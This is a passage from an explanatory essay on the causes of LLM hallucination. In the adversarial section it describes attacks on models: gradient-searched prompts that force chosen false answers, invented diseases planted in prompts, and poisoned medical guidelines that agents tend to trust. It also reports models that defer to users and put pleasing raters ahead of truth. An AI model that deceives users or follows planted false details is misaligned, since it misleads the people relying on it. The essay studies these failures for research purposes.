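A question about a stranger's birthday is different. People have written "When was she born?" in many forms, and the expected answer is always a date, so the question is easy to understand even though the model lacks the date itself.

| | The answer is available | The answer is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary input** | "What is the capital of France?" | "When was this little-known chemist born?" |
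| **Unusual input** | The question about France with a typo in every word | A recording of an electric fan, with nobody speaking |

Typos alone can cause errors. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) added a single typo to 5% of the words in a broad multiple-choice exam. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 91.3% to 86.5% for the reasoning model GPT-5-thinking-nano. Correcting the spelling would restore the lost accuracy, but rewording the question about the chemist would not help, because the model needs the date or a document that contains it.

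A perfect detector of unusual inputs would flag both cases in the bottom row and neither in the top row. It would reject a question about France that a model could probably answer, and accept the question about the chemist.

The chemist's name is often unfamiliar even when the rest of the question is not, and Claude's internal check uses this. But suppose two chemists are equally famous, and the training text gives the birthday of only one. Then p(x), the probability of the input, could be the same for both questions. The difference is in what the model learned about p(y|x), the probability of each answer given the question, and inspecting the question alone can't reveal it.

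### Where the training distribution ends

Whether the birthday question is out of distribution depends on where the distribution ends, which is hard to define for a model trained on much of the internet. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) calls the boundary "blurry". Researchers seldom have a complete list of such a model's training data.

If an input had to match training text exactly to be in distribution, almost every input would be out of distribution. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible strings of 20 tokens, so most long prompts are new. If an input only had to resemble some kind of text on the internet, almost nothing would be out of distribution. Any useful definition lies between these extremes and depends on which features of the input we compare with the training data. The question about the chemist is familiar in its wording,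 perhaps unfamiliar in its subject, and new in the fact it asks for.

Suresh, Stanley and their co-authors avoided this difficulty by training a small model only on simple stories without typos, so any typo was clearly outside the training distribution. Putting typos in every word raised the number of active concepts in one layer by nearly 30%. The measurement is clean only because the researchers controlled all of the model's training data.

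A language model also has more than one training distribution, since fine-tuning uses different text from pretraining. The setting in which the model is used can change too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a model may do well on a benchmark that resembles its pretraining data and still fail when its goals, tools or hidden assumptions change.

If a question counted as out of distribution (OOD) whenever the model lacked the answer, nearly every invented fact would be an OOD error by definition. But the label would no longer explain anything or help anyone find the error in advance.

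### The open-world argument

Xu argues that the world will always present cases beyond the boundary, so he doesn't have to locate it. In his October 2025 paper, he describes a language model as a mapping from input text to output text, learned from a finite number of examples. Many mappings fit the same examples but give different outputs on other inputs. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, none of these mappings is better than the others without some assumption about future cases.

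In what Xu calls a closed world, new cases follow the same distribution as the training examples, so more data can reduce errors. In an open world, time, space and the range of tasks are unbounded, and no amount of experience guarantees that the next answer will be correct. He gives Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that is fed at the same hour every day and still expects to be fed on the day it is slaughtered.

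Xu does not count an answer as a hallucination if it was once correct, such as the name of a former capital city. He does count false memorisation, where the output contradicts the training data, and thinks it can be corrected in principle. He also counts false generalisation, where the model wrongly applies what it has learned to a new case, and considers this inevitable in an open world.

He rejects two possible remedies. A system that said "I don't know" to everything outside its records would be useless, because someone who has told it that 1 + 1 = 2 and x × 2 = x + x expects it to work out 1 × 2. A separate hallucination detector would also have to generalise to new cases, so it would make mistakes too.

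The argument shows that no learner can be certain of avoiding every error in an unpredictable world, but it reveals little about how often a model must hallucinate. A model can work out 1 × 2 and still decline to give a stranger's birthday. It will sometimes choose wrongly between answering and abstaining, but perhaps only rarely.

Invented birthdays also fit Xu's categories poorly. A birthday that never appeared in the training data cannot be a false memory of that data. Xu describes false generalisation as missing an answer that is "inferable from a human perspective", but nobody can infer a stranger's date of birth. His broader description, a wrong extension to cases outside the training set, covers the birthday, but it also covers an image classifier labelling a photograph of a bear "panda", so it does not connect hallucination specifically with unfamiliar inputs.

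Hallucination also does not require an open world, because the birthday questions in Kalai and colleagues' analysis come from the same distribution as the training examples. Adding the missing birthdays to the training data would correct those errors. By contrast, a longer record of past feedings would only have strengthened the turkey's mistaken expectation.

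## Is hallucination an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that someone altered on purpose. Most hallucinations are answers to questions that nobody altered, such as one about a stranger's birthday, so they are not literally adversarial examples. Hallucinations and adversarial errors could still share a cause, if the sensitivity that lets an attacker produce a false answer also produces false answers when there is no attacker. Yao, Ning and colleagues (2023) argue along these lines in *LLM Lies* that hallucination "may be another view of adversarial examples".

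In their subtitle, Yao and colleagues call hallucinations features rather than bugs, a phrase that comes from Ilyas and colleagues' paper on images. Ilyas and colleagues used "features" to mean useful patterns in the training data, whereas Yao and colleagues mean that the weakness is built into language models.

### Prompts that produce a chosen falsehood

Yao and colleagues collected common-knowledge questions, such as who won the US presidential election in 2020, along with the models' correct answers. They turned each answer into a falsehood by changing its subject, verb or object, so that "Joe Biden" became "Donald Trump", for example. A program then searched for the prompt x that made the false answer ỹ as probable as possible:

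maximise over x: log p(ỹ | x)

The program swapped one token at a time, using the model's gradients to pick promising replacements. One version of the attack started from the real question and could change only a limited number of tokens. The other started from random tokens, and the prompt didn't have to make sense. People then judged whether the model's reply matched the chosen falsehood.

| Prompt | Vicuna-7B | LLaMA2-7B-chat |
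|---|---|---|
| Real question with some tokens changed | 92.31% | 53.85% |
| Nonsense | 80.77% | 30.77% |

Both models were small even for 2023, and the test was small too. All four success rates are multiples of 1/26, so there were probably 26 questions, and each one would move a rate by almost four percentage points. The 30.77% rate is for nonsense prompts of 20 tokens, and the same model's rate rose to 65.38% with 30 tokens.

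*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023) compared successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen, including models as recent as GPT-4o and Qwen3. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more robust overall, but newer and larger models were not consistently harder to mislead. Of three successive versions of GPT-3.5, the middle one was the best at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules, but the worst at classifying altered text and at rejecting hallucinated answers. This is a slight hint that the last two weaknesses occur together. However, in the hallucination test, models chose between a correct answer and an invented one, so the results do not show how well Yao and colleagues' attack would work on a current model.

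The altered questions are also much less subtle than the altered panda. Most contain obvious garbage, and many contain a hint of the false answer. The prompt that led Vicuna to name Barry Diller as the founder of Apple included "Barry", and the one that led it to name Napoleon as the sixteenth US president included "Napole". A limit on the number of changed tokens does not work like a limit on pixel values, because changing one word can change a question's meaning. The attack on a question about when the Second World War started turned "when" into "where", among other changes.

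In two of the published examples, LLaMA2 gave the false answer and then corrected it. It attributed *Romeo and Juliet* to Charles Dickens, then wrote that Shakespeare was the author, not Dickens. The attack had forced the opening words of the reply but had not removed the correct fact from the model.

### What the theorem proves

Yao and colleagues also offer a proof that the right change to the input can produce any output. It concerns attention, the operation that lets a language model combine information from different positions in a text. The model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The output of an attention block at position i is then a weighted average:

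o_i = Σ A_ij × W e_j

The sum runs over the positions j in the text. e_j is the embedding at position j, W is a fixed matrix, and the weights A_ij add up to 1.

To get the output for a target token t, the proof adds e_t − e_j to the embedding e_j at every position. Every embedding then equals e_t, so their weighted average is also e_t, whatever the weights are.

Suppose the embeddings are single numbers, 1, 4 and 9, with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and W is 1. The output is 5.9. If the target is 2, the changes used in the proof are +1, −2 and −7, which make all three inputs 2, so the output is 2.

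This replaces the entire input with copies of the target. The equivalent for images would be to change a classifier's answer from panda to gibbon by replacing every pixel with one from a picture of a gibbon, which would be unsurprising. Adversarial examples were puzzling because tiny changes were enough, and the theorem puts no limit on the size of the change. It also covers only one attention block and allows embeddings that match no real token, which a user could not type.

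Researchers got Vicuna to produce 99.86% of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary by adjusting its input embeddings. This confirms that changing the input can produce almost any output. But any useful language model's output has to depend on its input, so the result does little to explain why the model gives false answers to ordinary questions.

### From a possible cause to an actual one

Yao and colleagues define a hallucination as any response that states a non-existent fact, so every false answer they forced out of a model counts as one. But this doesn't show that other hallucinations arise in the same way, because the same kind of error can have different causes.

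There is also reason to doubt that the causes are the same. The attack was designed for questions the model could already answer, and worked by pulling it away from the right answer. When asked for a stranger's birthday, the model has no right answer to be pulled away from. An attacker could make it say 3 July instead of 15 June, but both dates would be wrong.

One of the paper's own examples shows LLaMA2 producing a falsehood without an attack. When asked the original question, what landmark divides the Earth into northern and southern hemispheres, the model answered that it was the South Pole, located at zero degrees latitude. The altered prompt only replaced this wrong answer with another, the prime meridian.

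A more direct test would take unaltered questions that a model gets wrong and reword them slightly without changing their meaning. If the model then often answered correctly, sensitivity to wording would be a plausible cause of the original errors. Some false answers do disappear when a user rephrases the question, and the comparison with adversarial examples is more convincing for those answers than for invented birthdays.

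Vicuna's probabilities for the first token of its reply were usually more spread out, meaning higher in entropy, after an attack than after a normal question. Yao and colleagues therefore tried having the model refuse any prompt that pushed this entropy above a threshold. At a threshold of 1.6, the model answered all the original questions but refused 61.5% of the altered questions and 46.1% of the nonsense prompts. Villani and colleagues' detector for ordinary hallucinations also uses high entropy as a signal. As with the detectors borrowed from image classifiers, this overlap is only weak evidence that the two kinds of failure have the same cause.

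### One extra word in a translation

The best evidence for a connection comes from machine translation. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) showed that inserting a single token into the source sentence could easily make translation programs produce text "completely untethered from the source material".

The researchers counted a translation as hallucinated if it shared almost no words with the program's translation of the original sentence, and they excluded sentences whose original translation was already bad. According to *Hallucination*, a set of online notes on this research, they could produce a hallucination for 73% of German test sentences when the program always chose the most probable next token. This fell to 48% when it used beam search, which tracks several partial translations and picks the best. A small transformer, the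 kind of network now used in chatbots, hallucinated about 15% of the time.

This is much closer to the panda example than Yao and colleagues' prompts are, because the change is small and should barely affect the correct translation, yet the result is badly wrong. However, some connection between hallucination and adversarial examples was inevitable, because the researchers counted a translation as a hallucination only if it changed drastically after an insertion. An unrelated sentence that the program produced both with and without the extra token would not have counted.

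Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, looked for the cause. They suspected that the fragile sentences were ones the program had learned by heart, so they measured how much each training sentence depended on memory:

memorisation of a sentence = average score of models trained with it − average score of models trained without it

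The score measures how closely a model's translation matches the reference translation. A sentence gets a high value if a model can translate it only after seeing that exact sentence. For example, "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", with the reference "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble", had a value of 0.94.

The researchers took the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 others at random. They put each of 30 common tokens, one at a time, at the start of every sentence. At least one of the tokens caused a hallucination in 51 of the memorised sentences, but in only one of the random ones. The gap was much smaller when they measured memorisation with a score that gave credit only for an exact match, with hallucinations in 8 memorised sentences and 4 random ones.

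This resembles Nakkiran's experiment with black and white images, in which a network became fragile by fitting mislabelled examples. The memorised sentences were mostly unusual rather than mislabelled, but in both cases the network had learned particular examples instead of a general rule, and a small change to the input was enough to make its output wrong. Learning of this kind may cause both some hallucinations and some adversarial examples.

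These hallucinations also differ from adversarial images in that they don't need an attacker to choose the change carefully. The 51 fragile sentences produced 431 hallucinations, so on average eight or nine of the 30 common tokens, more than a quarter, triggered one in each sentence. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) describes a collection of English-to-Chinese hallucinations that includes 623 triggered by misspellings and 270 by random capital letters, both of which people produce by accident.

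### Hallucination without the extra word

Translation programs also hallucinate on unaltered sentences. Raunak and colleagues suspected that these "natural" hallucinations usually came from training data that paired sentences with the wrong translations, a common fault in text collected from the web. They tested this by adding 21,000 mismatched pairs, about 12% of the total, to the training data for a German–English program. The table shows how many of 21 test sentences then got a hallucinated translation.

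| Mismatched pairs added to the training data | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 21,000 sentences, each with a different wrong translation | 7 | 3 |
| 21,000 sentences sharing 21 wrong translations | 9 | 2 |
| 21 sentences, each with 1,000 wrong translations | 16 | 10 |

The kind of mismatch affected the kind of hallucination. When many different sentences were paired with the same wrong translation, the program often copied a wrong translation in full. For example, given a German sentence about an unpleasant situation that the speaker hoped to avoid, it wrote about a football player who had never experienced such a victory. When the same sentence was paired with many wrong translations, the program tended to repeat phrases. The last row counts only hallucinations with repeated phrases. The program's score on ordinary test sentences hardly changed in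 any of these cases, so a developer could easily miss the problem.

So the same program can hallucinate because someone added a word, or because its training data were faulty. For the first cause, Raunak and colleagues recommend training methods that discourage memorisation, or extra examples similar to the rare sentences. For the second, they recommend filtering out mismatched pairs or reducing their influence on training. They did not test these remedies.

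The two causes may not account for everything. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) found that hallucinations were strongly associated with source sentences containing at least one token outside the model's vocabulary. Nobody had inserted those tokens, but they may have disrupted the translation much as deliberately inserted tokens do. They also make the input unfamiliar, so the result supports the comparison with out-of-distribution errors at least as well as the comparison with adversarial examples.

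The warning signs of natural hallucinations and those caused by altered sentences also overlap. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* used hallucinations from altered sentences to learn how each source word's contribution to a translation changes when the program hallucinates. A detector based on these changes also worked on natural hallucinations. However, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) report that earlier detection methods performed poorly when programs were not artificially encouraged to hallucinate, and that the probability of the translation alone was a better indicator. Their own detector estimates how much of a translation comes from the source sentence and how much from the words already written. Both detectors check whether the program is still using the source, and failure to do so seems to be what altered and natural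 cases have in common.

This is hard to extend to chatbots. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* warns that hallucinations in translation are unlike those in question answering. A translation system's input contains the whole meaning it has to convey, and the system goes wrong by ignoring that input. A chatbot asked for a stranger's birthday can use every word of the question and still lack the date.

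### A disease that does not exist

People can also lead a chatbot into a falsehood with a readable prompt. In a 2025 study led by Mahmud Omar, researchers wrote fictional patient cases, each containing one invented disease, symptom or test. Chatbots routinely elaborated on the invented detail, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. In an example from HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* (2025), one chatbot described the invented "Casper-Lew Syndrome" as a rare neurological condition with fever, neck stiffness and headaches.

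The researchers tested six chatbots with 300 queries, and the share of hallucinated replies ranged from 50% to 82%. When they added a line warning that some of the information might be inaccurate, the rate fell to around 45%. The rate for GPT-4o, which did best, fell from about 50% to less than 25%.

These prompts are not adversarial examples, although they resemble an attack because someone planted the detail to cause an error. The altered panda is still a panda, so the network should have ignored the change. An invented disease such as "Casper-Lew Syndrome" changes the correct answer, so the chatbot should have said that no such disease is known. Its mistake is more like that of someone who answers the question about Moses and the ark without objecting to the name.

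The false detail also misleads the model through its meaning. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) describes a later study of 20 models, in which false medical claims were more likely to mislead a model in realistic discharge notes than in social media conversations. A pattern of faint pixel changes has no such apparent authority, and warning an ordinary image classifier that the picture may be misleading cannot help it.

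Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, tested small changes in meaning more directly. They gave 21 models a medical case and asked them to choose between two versions of a guideline, one authentic and one with a single harmful alteration. Random choice would select the altered version 50% of the time. The models chose it 40.6% of the time overall, but between 54.2% and 61.7% of the time for the most dangerous alterations, such as wrong doses and deleted allergy information.

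One possible reason is that developers train chatbots to be helpful. Danielle Bitterman, a senior researcher on a study of drug-safety questions, concludes in Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* that general-purpose models tend to put helpfulness ahead of critical thinking. If so, the error, like guessing, comes partly from what developers reward. A model may also not be able to tell an invented disease from a rare one. Neither explanation requires the fragile patterns or sharply bent boundaries that researchers have found in image classifiers.

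A false detail can also enter a prompt by mistake, as when a patient misremembers the name of a disease. The chatbot would have no way to distinguish this from an attack.

### Training against altered prompts

If hallucination and adversarial vulnerability had the same cause, adversarial training should reduce both. In machine translation, Agarwal and colleagues used a similar method against hallucinations triggered by an inserted token. Adding an altered copy of every training sentence significantly reduced how often their program hallucinated. But according to the notes on their experiment, the program mainly became more resistant to the kinds of token and the positions it had trained on. Adversarially trained image classifiers have the same limitation.

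This success does not show what happens on unaltered inputs. Yao and colleagues did not try adversarial training, which they considered impractical for large language models because training them takes so long and costs so much. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies, lists adversarial training as a main defence against malicious prompts. For hallucination, it lists training on human feedback and adding to the training data. This division shows which tools researchers use for each problem, but it doesn't show whether adversarial training would also reduce hallucination.

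Adversarial training would probably help little when the model lacks a fact. It needs a correct answer for every altered input. If the trainers supply a stranger's real birthday, the model may learn the date, but it could have learned it from the unaltered question. If they supply "I don't know", they teach the model to abstain, which Kang and colleagues achieved without adversarial inputs.

Trainers could reward the model for giving the same answer to a question and to altered versions of it, without supplying the correct answer. That might help with facts the model knows but gets wrong when the wording changes. But when the model doesn't know the fact, such as a stranger's birthday, its guesses could go from varying to being the same false date every time, and a safeguard that compares two answers would no longer catch the error.

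## Arguments that hallucination is a distinct kind of error, or several

Hallucination does not fully match any of the older errors, because a model can hallucinate with well-calibrated probabilities, on ordinary questions and without an attacker. It could still be a mixture of those errors, so these differences alone do not show that it is a new kind. Several writers argue that it is, pointing to what generative models produce, their ability to decline a question, their indifference to truth or their effect on readers. Kim and colleagues argue that there are two kinds of hallucination and offer a test that separates them.

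### Outputs with many parts

An image classifier picks one label, whereas a generative model produces an output with many parts. Rathkopf (2025) argues in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science* that this added complexity makes a new kind of error possible. Most of his examples are scientific. AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts the structures of molecules, can generate detailed structure in parts of a protein that have no fixed shape. Programs that generate medical images have drawn a fracture-like line in an unbroken bone.

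His argument starts from the number of possible outputs. A chain of 100 amino acids has about 10^130 possible sequences, and even the largest training set covers a tiny fraction of them. A generative model therefore often has little relevant training data for what it generates. It also tends to learn short-range patterns better than long-range ones, so each part of its output can be plausible even when the whole is wrong. For example, a protein may have chemically sound fragments but an unstable fold, and an essay may have coherent paragraphs but an incoherent argument.

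Rathkopf also describes an experiment in which Aithal and colleagues trained a diffusion model on points from eight well-separated clusters. The model generated some points in the gaps between the clusters. The true density of the data drops sharply at the edge of each cluster, but the network had learned a smoother version. An ordinary classifier can't make this mistake, because it has no label halfway between "panda" and "gibbon".

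One objection is that a chatbot's hallucination might be just a series of ordinary classification errors, because a language model chooses each token from a fixed list. Rathkopf himself notes that language models produce sequences of discrete tokens, and he sets them apart from the scientific models he discusses for that reason.

The reply is that a claim can be false without any of its tokens being false. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and "Albert Einstein was born in Ulm" are both true. "Marie Curie was born in Ulm" is false, but the word "Ulm" is not false on its own. During training, a token counts as wrong if it differs from the next token in the text, whether or not the text is true. A model that predicts "the tenth of September" where the text has "10 September" makes several token errors but no false claim. If the text says the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, a model that predicts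 every token correctly still makes a false claim.

This is a good reply to the view that hallucinations are misclassified tokens, but it does not separate hallucination from classification in general, because a classifier's label is also a claim about a whole picture, and Kalai and colleagues' theorem works by classifying whole answers. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* instead proposes that an error concerns the output while a hallucination concerns the world that the output implies. But the label "gibbon" implies a world with a gibbon in the photograph, just as an invented dissertation title implies a world in which someone wrote that dissertation.

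Some hallucinations also need no composition. A classifier with 365 labels, one for each date, could be trained to match names to birthdays. Given a name that wasn't in its training data, it would pick a date with no basis, as a chatbot does.

Composition matters more for longer answers, because errors accumulate. If a reference has five parts and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole reference is right only 33% of the time. In a real answer the parts are not independent, since each token becomes part of the input for the next. Kim and colleagues describe how false information can "snowball" when a model elaborates on a flawed premise to stay consistent with it. For example, a model that has invented a dissertation title may go on to summarise its chapters. A classifier that returns one label never receives its own answer as input, so this kind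 of error is new compared with those of image classifiers.

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) finds a related problem in world models, which predict how a scene, such as one in a video game, will change. In Pong, for example, a model may predict that the ball teleports back into play after a player scores. Such implausible predictions are most common in situations that the training data cover poorly. The paper distinguishes them from an error that occurs before the model predicts anything. When shown an unfamiliar maze, a model may reconstruct it with the walls of a different maze from its training data. This is the older kind of error, a failure on an unfamiliar input, so a generative model can make both older and newer kinds of error.

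### Errors that are hard to anticipate

Rathkopf focuses mainly on how composition affects people's ability to foresee errors. He calls an error a "corrosive hallucination" if it changes the conclusions people draw, does not come from a deliberate simplification, and cannot be anticipated by any known method of predicting when it is likely. He thinks classifier errors are easier to anticipate. For instance, researchers can darken X-ray images step by step and see when a classifier begins to fail. This kind of testing is much harder for generated images or molecules because they can be wrong in so many ways.

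The contrast in predictability is weaker than it looks. Classifiers had done well on new photographs for some time, and it was a surprise when Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples very close to nearly every photograph. But some hallucinations are fairly predictable. The share of facts of a given type that appear only once in the training data indicates how often a base model will invent facts of that type, and the errors in Pong cluster where data are scarce.

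Whether an error is corrosive also depends on what researchers know. If someone discovers how to predict it, it stops being corrosive even though the model has not changed. This suits Rathkopf's purpose of showing that scientists can manage such errors, but it makes the category a poor guide to their causes.

His main example of good management, AlphaFold 3, also relies on a familiar remedy, confidence scores. Its developers penalised physically impossible structures during training, such as those with atoms too close together, and had the program score its confidence in each part of a predicted structure so that scientists know which parts to distrust. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector for image classifiers flagged low-confidence predictions too, but it gave one score for the whole image.

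### Declining to answer

A language model can write "I don't know", but a basic classifier has to choose a label even when none is correct. Hallucination might therefore seem to be a different kind of failure, since the model gave a false reply when it could have given a correct one.

Classifiers that can decline to answer are much older than chatbots, however. In 1970 C. K. Chow analysed the best rule for a recognition program that may reject an input instead of labelling it. Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a rejection costs t, and a correct label costs nothing. If the most probable label has a probability p of being correct, the expected cost of giving it is 1 − p. The program should therefore answer only if

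p ≥ 1 − t

With a rejection cost of 0.25, for example, it should answer when p is at least 75%.

This is the same decision that Kalai and colleagues want chatbots to make. Under their scoring, with a penalty of L points for a wrong answer, abstaining gives up 1 point compared with a correct answer, and a wrong answer gives up 1 + L. Dividing both by 1 + L puts them on Chow's scale, so

t = 1 / (1 + L), and 1 − t = L / (1 + L)

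A penalty of 3 points gives a rejection cost of 0.25 and the same 75% threshold, so the choice between guessing and abstaining is not specific to generative models.

Classifiers and chatbots usually abstain differently. Chow's scheme applies a separate rule to the finished probabilities to determine whether to release the answer. A chatbot's "I don't know" is text that the model has learned to produce, and nothing guarantees that it appears when the probability of a correct answer is low. The remedy is therefore partly different, because developers have to teach the model when to abstain as well as choose a threshold. They can also add an external rule, as Kalai and colleagues did with the safeguard that compares two answers.

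Neither method helps much when the probabilities are badly wrong. Chow's rule would accept the label "motorcycle" for an image of static if the classifier gave it 99% confidence, just as comparing two answers would accept a falsehood that a chatbot repeats in both.

### Indifference to truth

In 2024 Hicks and colleagues at the University of Glasgow argued that chatbots produce "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech whose speaker doesn't care whether it is true. They restate the argument in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*. When Macbeth hallucinates a dagger, his eyesight, which normally represents the world well, has failed. A language model produces true and false statements in the same way, by generating a likely continuation of a text. No step checks whether the text is true, so on this view a false statement is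 not a malfunction.

But this describes true statements equally well. The Glasgow group accepts this, writing that ChatGPT is "bullshitting even when it says true things". A description that fits every output cannot identify a kind of error, though their point may still be a good reason to avoid the word "hallucination".

*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) has the same problem. It argues that hallucination is intrinsic to the transformer, the type of network in today's chatbots, because a transformer produces coherent language without access to the world. But a transformer also lacks that access when it produces true sentences. Older types of network also hallucinated, including some of the translation programs that Agarwal and colleagues tested in 2018.

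Andrew Routledge, a political theorist, disputes the claim that language models are indifferent to truth. In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge (2025) compares a language model to a compass, which responds only to a magnetic field but still helps people find north. The most probable next word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the one that makes the sentence true. He adds that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive, which a chatbot lacks. An actor rehearsing a script is also indifferent to its truth, but nobody would call that bullshit. In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, a journal article on the same dispute, Routledge (2025) accepts that the failure of the bullshit argument still reveals something about what language models are for.

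The argument rests on a real difference in training. An image classifier learns from labels that people intended to be correct, so a wrong answer normally raises its loss. A base language model learns from text, and when the text contains a falsehood, predicting that falsehood lowers the loss. This helps explain why models repeat common misconceptions, but not why they invent birthdays, which Kalai and Vempala's proof predicts even when every training document is true.

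In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) makes a version of the argument specifically about errors. He attributes hallucinations to "epistemic indifference", a phrase he takes from Johan Fredrikzon, and contrasts them with honest mistakes and lies. An honest expert who makes a mistake was trying to be accurate, and a liar says what he believes to be false. Pritchard's evidence that a chatbot does neither is that it usually retracts a false statement as soon as a user challenges it, whereas a liar would probably defend it.

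A quick retraction is weak evidence of indifference. Models trained on human preferences may defer to a user's beliefs, so they might also retract true statements. A better test would be to challenge true and false answers in the same words and compare how often the model retracts each.

Pritchard's account also covers more than hallucination. He argues that a source can be right nearly all the time and still be unsafe, like a parachute that opens 99% of the time but nearly fails on every jump. His example is systems that caption one image correctly but fail on another that looks identical to people, which he groups with other kinds of hallucination. But this failure is adversarial vulnerability, which researchers first found in image classifiers. If indifference to truth explains both errors, it can't make hallucination a distinct kind of error.

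Indifference to truth would be more useful if treated as a quantity that varies between models. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) treats it this way, measuring four forms of it in two Llama models to see how reinforcement learning from human feedback changes them. It concludes that training a model to please the people who rate its answers systematically increases its disregard for truth. This suggests that part of the problem comes from what developers reward. Kalai and colleagues concluded the same about guessing, though they blame tests that give no credit for abstaining rather than human ratings.

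### The effect on readers

Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, compares hallucinations with human misinformation and concludes that they are a distinct form of it. People spread falsehoods because of biases, motives or a wish to deceive, and many countermeasures assume the source is such a person. A chatbot has no such beliefs or intentions. Readers may still trust its fluent, authoritative tone, and there is often no identifiable author to challenge.

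That may be so, but the comparison is with people. An image classifier has no beliefs or intentions either, so their absence does not distinguish hallucinations from the older errors of neural networks. The effect on readers is a matter of harm, and errors with different causes can do the same harm. Shao's opening example is an April Fool's story about microscopic bees that power computers, which Google's AI Overview presented as fact. The falsehood came from a published source, but it could mislead a reader just as easily as an invented one.

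Harm does matter for remedies aimed at readers, such as labels, disclaimers and advice on checking answers. Shao notes that researchers still need to test how persuasive hallucinations are, and that studies of labelling have had mixed results. A confident sentence and a classification with a percentage may well mislead readers to different degrees, but the difference would come from how the output is presented.

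### What researchers have been measuring

In the arguments so far, hallucination is a single kind of error. In October 2026 Kim and colleagues collected 91 text-focused papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and sorted them by how they defined the term.

| Definition of hallucination | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Any factual error | 40% |
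| A confident or plausible error | 35% |
| Output unfaithful to a source | 21% |
| Output that contradicts itself | 4% |

They also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. All but one agreed that hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. When asked which distinctions matter most, 19 chose the one between a model lacking the relevant knowledge and misapplying knowledge it has. Few papers had tested for this difference. About 15% of the 91 concluded that a model needed outside knowledge, and most of those had never checked whether rephrasing the question removed the error.

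Kim and colleagues argue on practical grounds that only unhedged answers should count as hallucinations, because readers have no cue to check a falsehood stated without hedging. Fluency no longer distinguishes one answer from another, they add, since current models are nearly always fluent.

### The re-elicitation test

To separate missing knowledge from misapplied knowledge, Kim and colleagues ask the same question in many ways. They used 30 rewordings with the same meaning and no added hints, several forms of instruction, and five settings for choosing tokens. If the model gets the original question wrong, the question receives one of three labels:

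- **Semantic illusion:** at least one variant produces the correct answer.
- **Confabulation:** every variant produces a wrong answer, and none produces an expression of doubt.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no variant produces the correct answer, but at least one produces an expression of doubt, such as "I don't know".

Kim and colleagues count only semantic illusions and confabulations as hallucinations. They take "semantic illusion" from psychological research on questions like the one about Moses and the ark, and use "confabulation" in its clinical sense of filling gaps in memory.

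The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on short factual questions, without access to documents. About ten rewordings were enough to give stable labels. The labels also remained stable when the program chose tokens differently. Llama's replies matched word for word only 34% of the time, but its labels agreed 85% of the time.

Trying more rewordings of a question can change an error's classification from confabulation to semantic illusion, because one of them may produce the right answer, but it can't do the reverse. The number of confabulations is therefore an upper limit on how many questions the model can't answer correctly under any wording.

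The test is less reliable in the other direction, because a correct answer to one rewording may be luck. If a model guesses at random among ten plausible answers for each of 30 rewordings, it will be right at least once about 96% of the time, and the question will count as a semantic illusion. For a birthday, with 365 possible dates, this would happen only about 8% of the time.

Luck could matter here, since correct answers were infrequent. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma answered about five of 30 rewordings correctly (17%) and Llama about four (13%). Kim and colleagues checked that the rewordings had not made the right answer more likely by hinting at it, but this does not rule out lucky guesses. On some of these questions, the model may have had only a vague idea of the answer.

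### What an invitation to abstain changes

The researchers labelled the questions twice, once with instructions that asked only for an answer and once with an added instruction that the model could say "I don't know" if uncertain.

| | Confabulations | Semantic illusions | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, no invitation | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Share of errors, with invitation | 4% | 64% | 32% |

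Nearly all the confabulations became expressions of uncertainty, while the share of semantic illusions barely changed. These models could therefore express uncertainty on most of the questions they could not answer under any wording. This fits Kalai and colleagues' view that many hallucinations are guesses a model could have withheld.

It does not mean that the model's original replies improved. The labels apply to questions, so a question counts as expressed uncertainty if the model admits doubt under any variant, even if it answered the original wording with a falsehood and no hedging. A user who does not invite the model to abstain could still receive that falsehood.

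The remaining 4% are questions that the model always got wrong and never expressed doubt about. They are good candidates for real overconfidence, although the wording of the replies does not reveal the probabilities behind them. They may also include misconceptions that the model learned from its training text. A model that has learned a falsehood well would repeat it however the question was worded, and would not abstain.

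### Results for 14 methods

Kim and colleagues then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The methods received the original questions without the rewordings or labels. Seven of them detect hallucinations by estimating the model's uncertainty. The table gives their average results, which varied widely between methods.

| | Confabulations | Semantic illusions | Expressed uncertainty |
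|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed, no invitation | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Errors missed, with invitation | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
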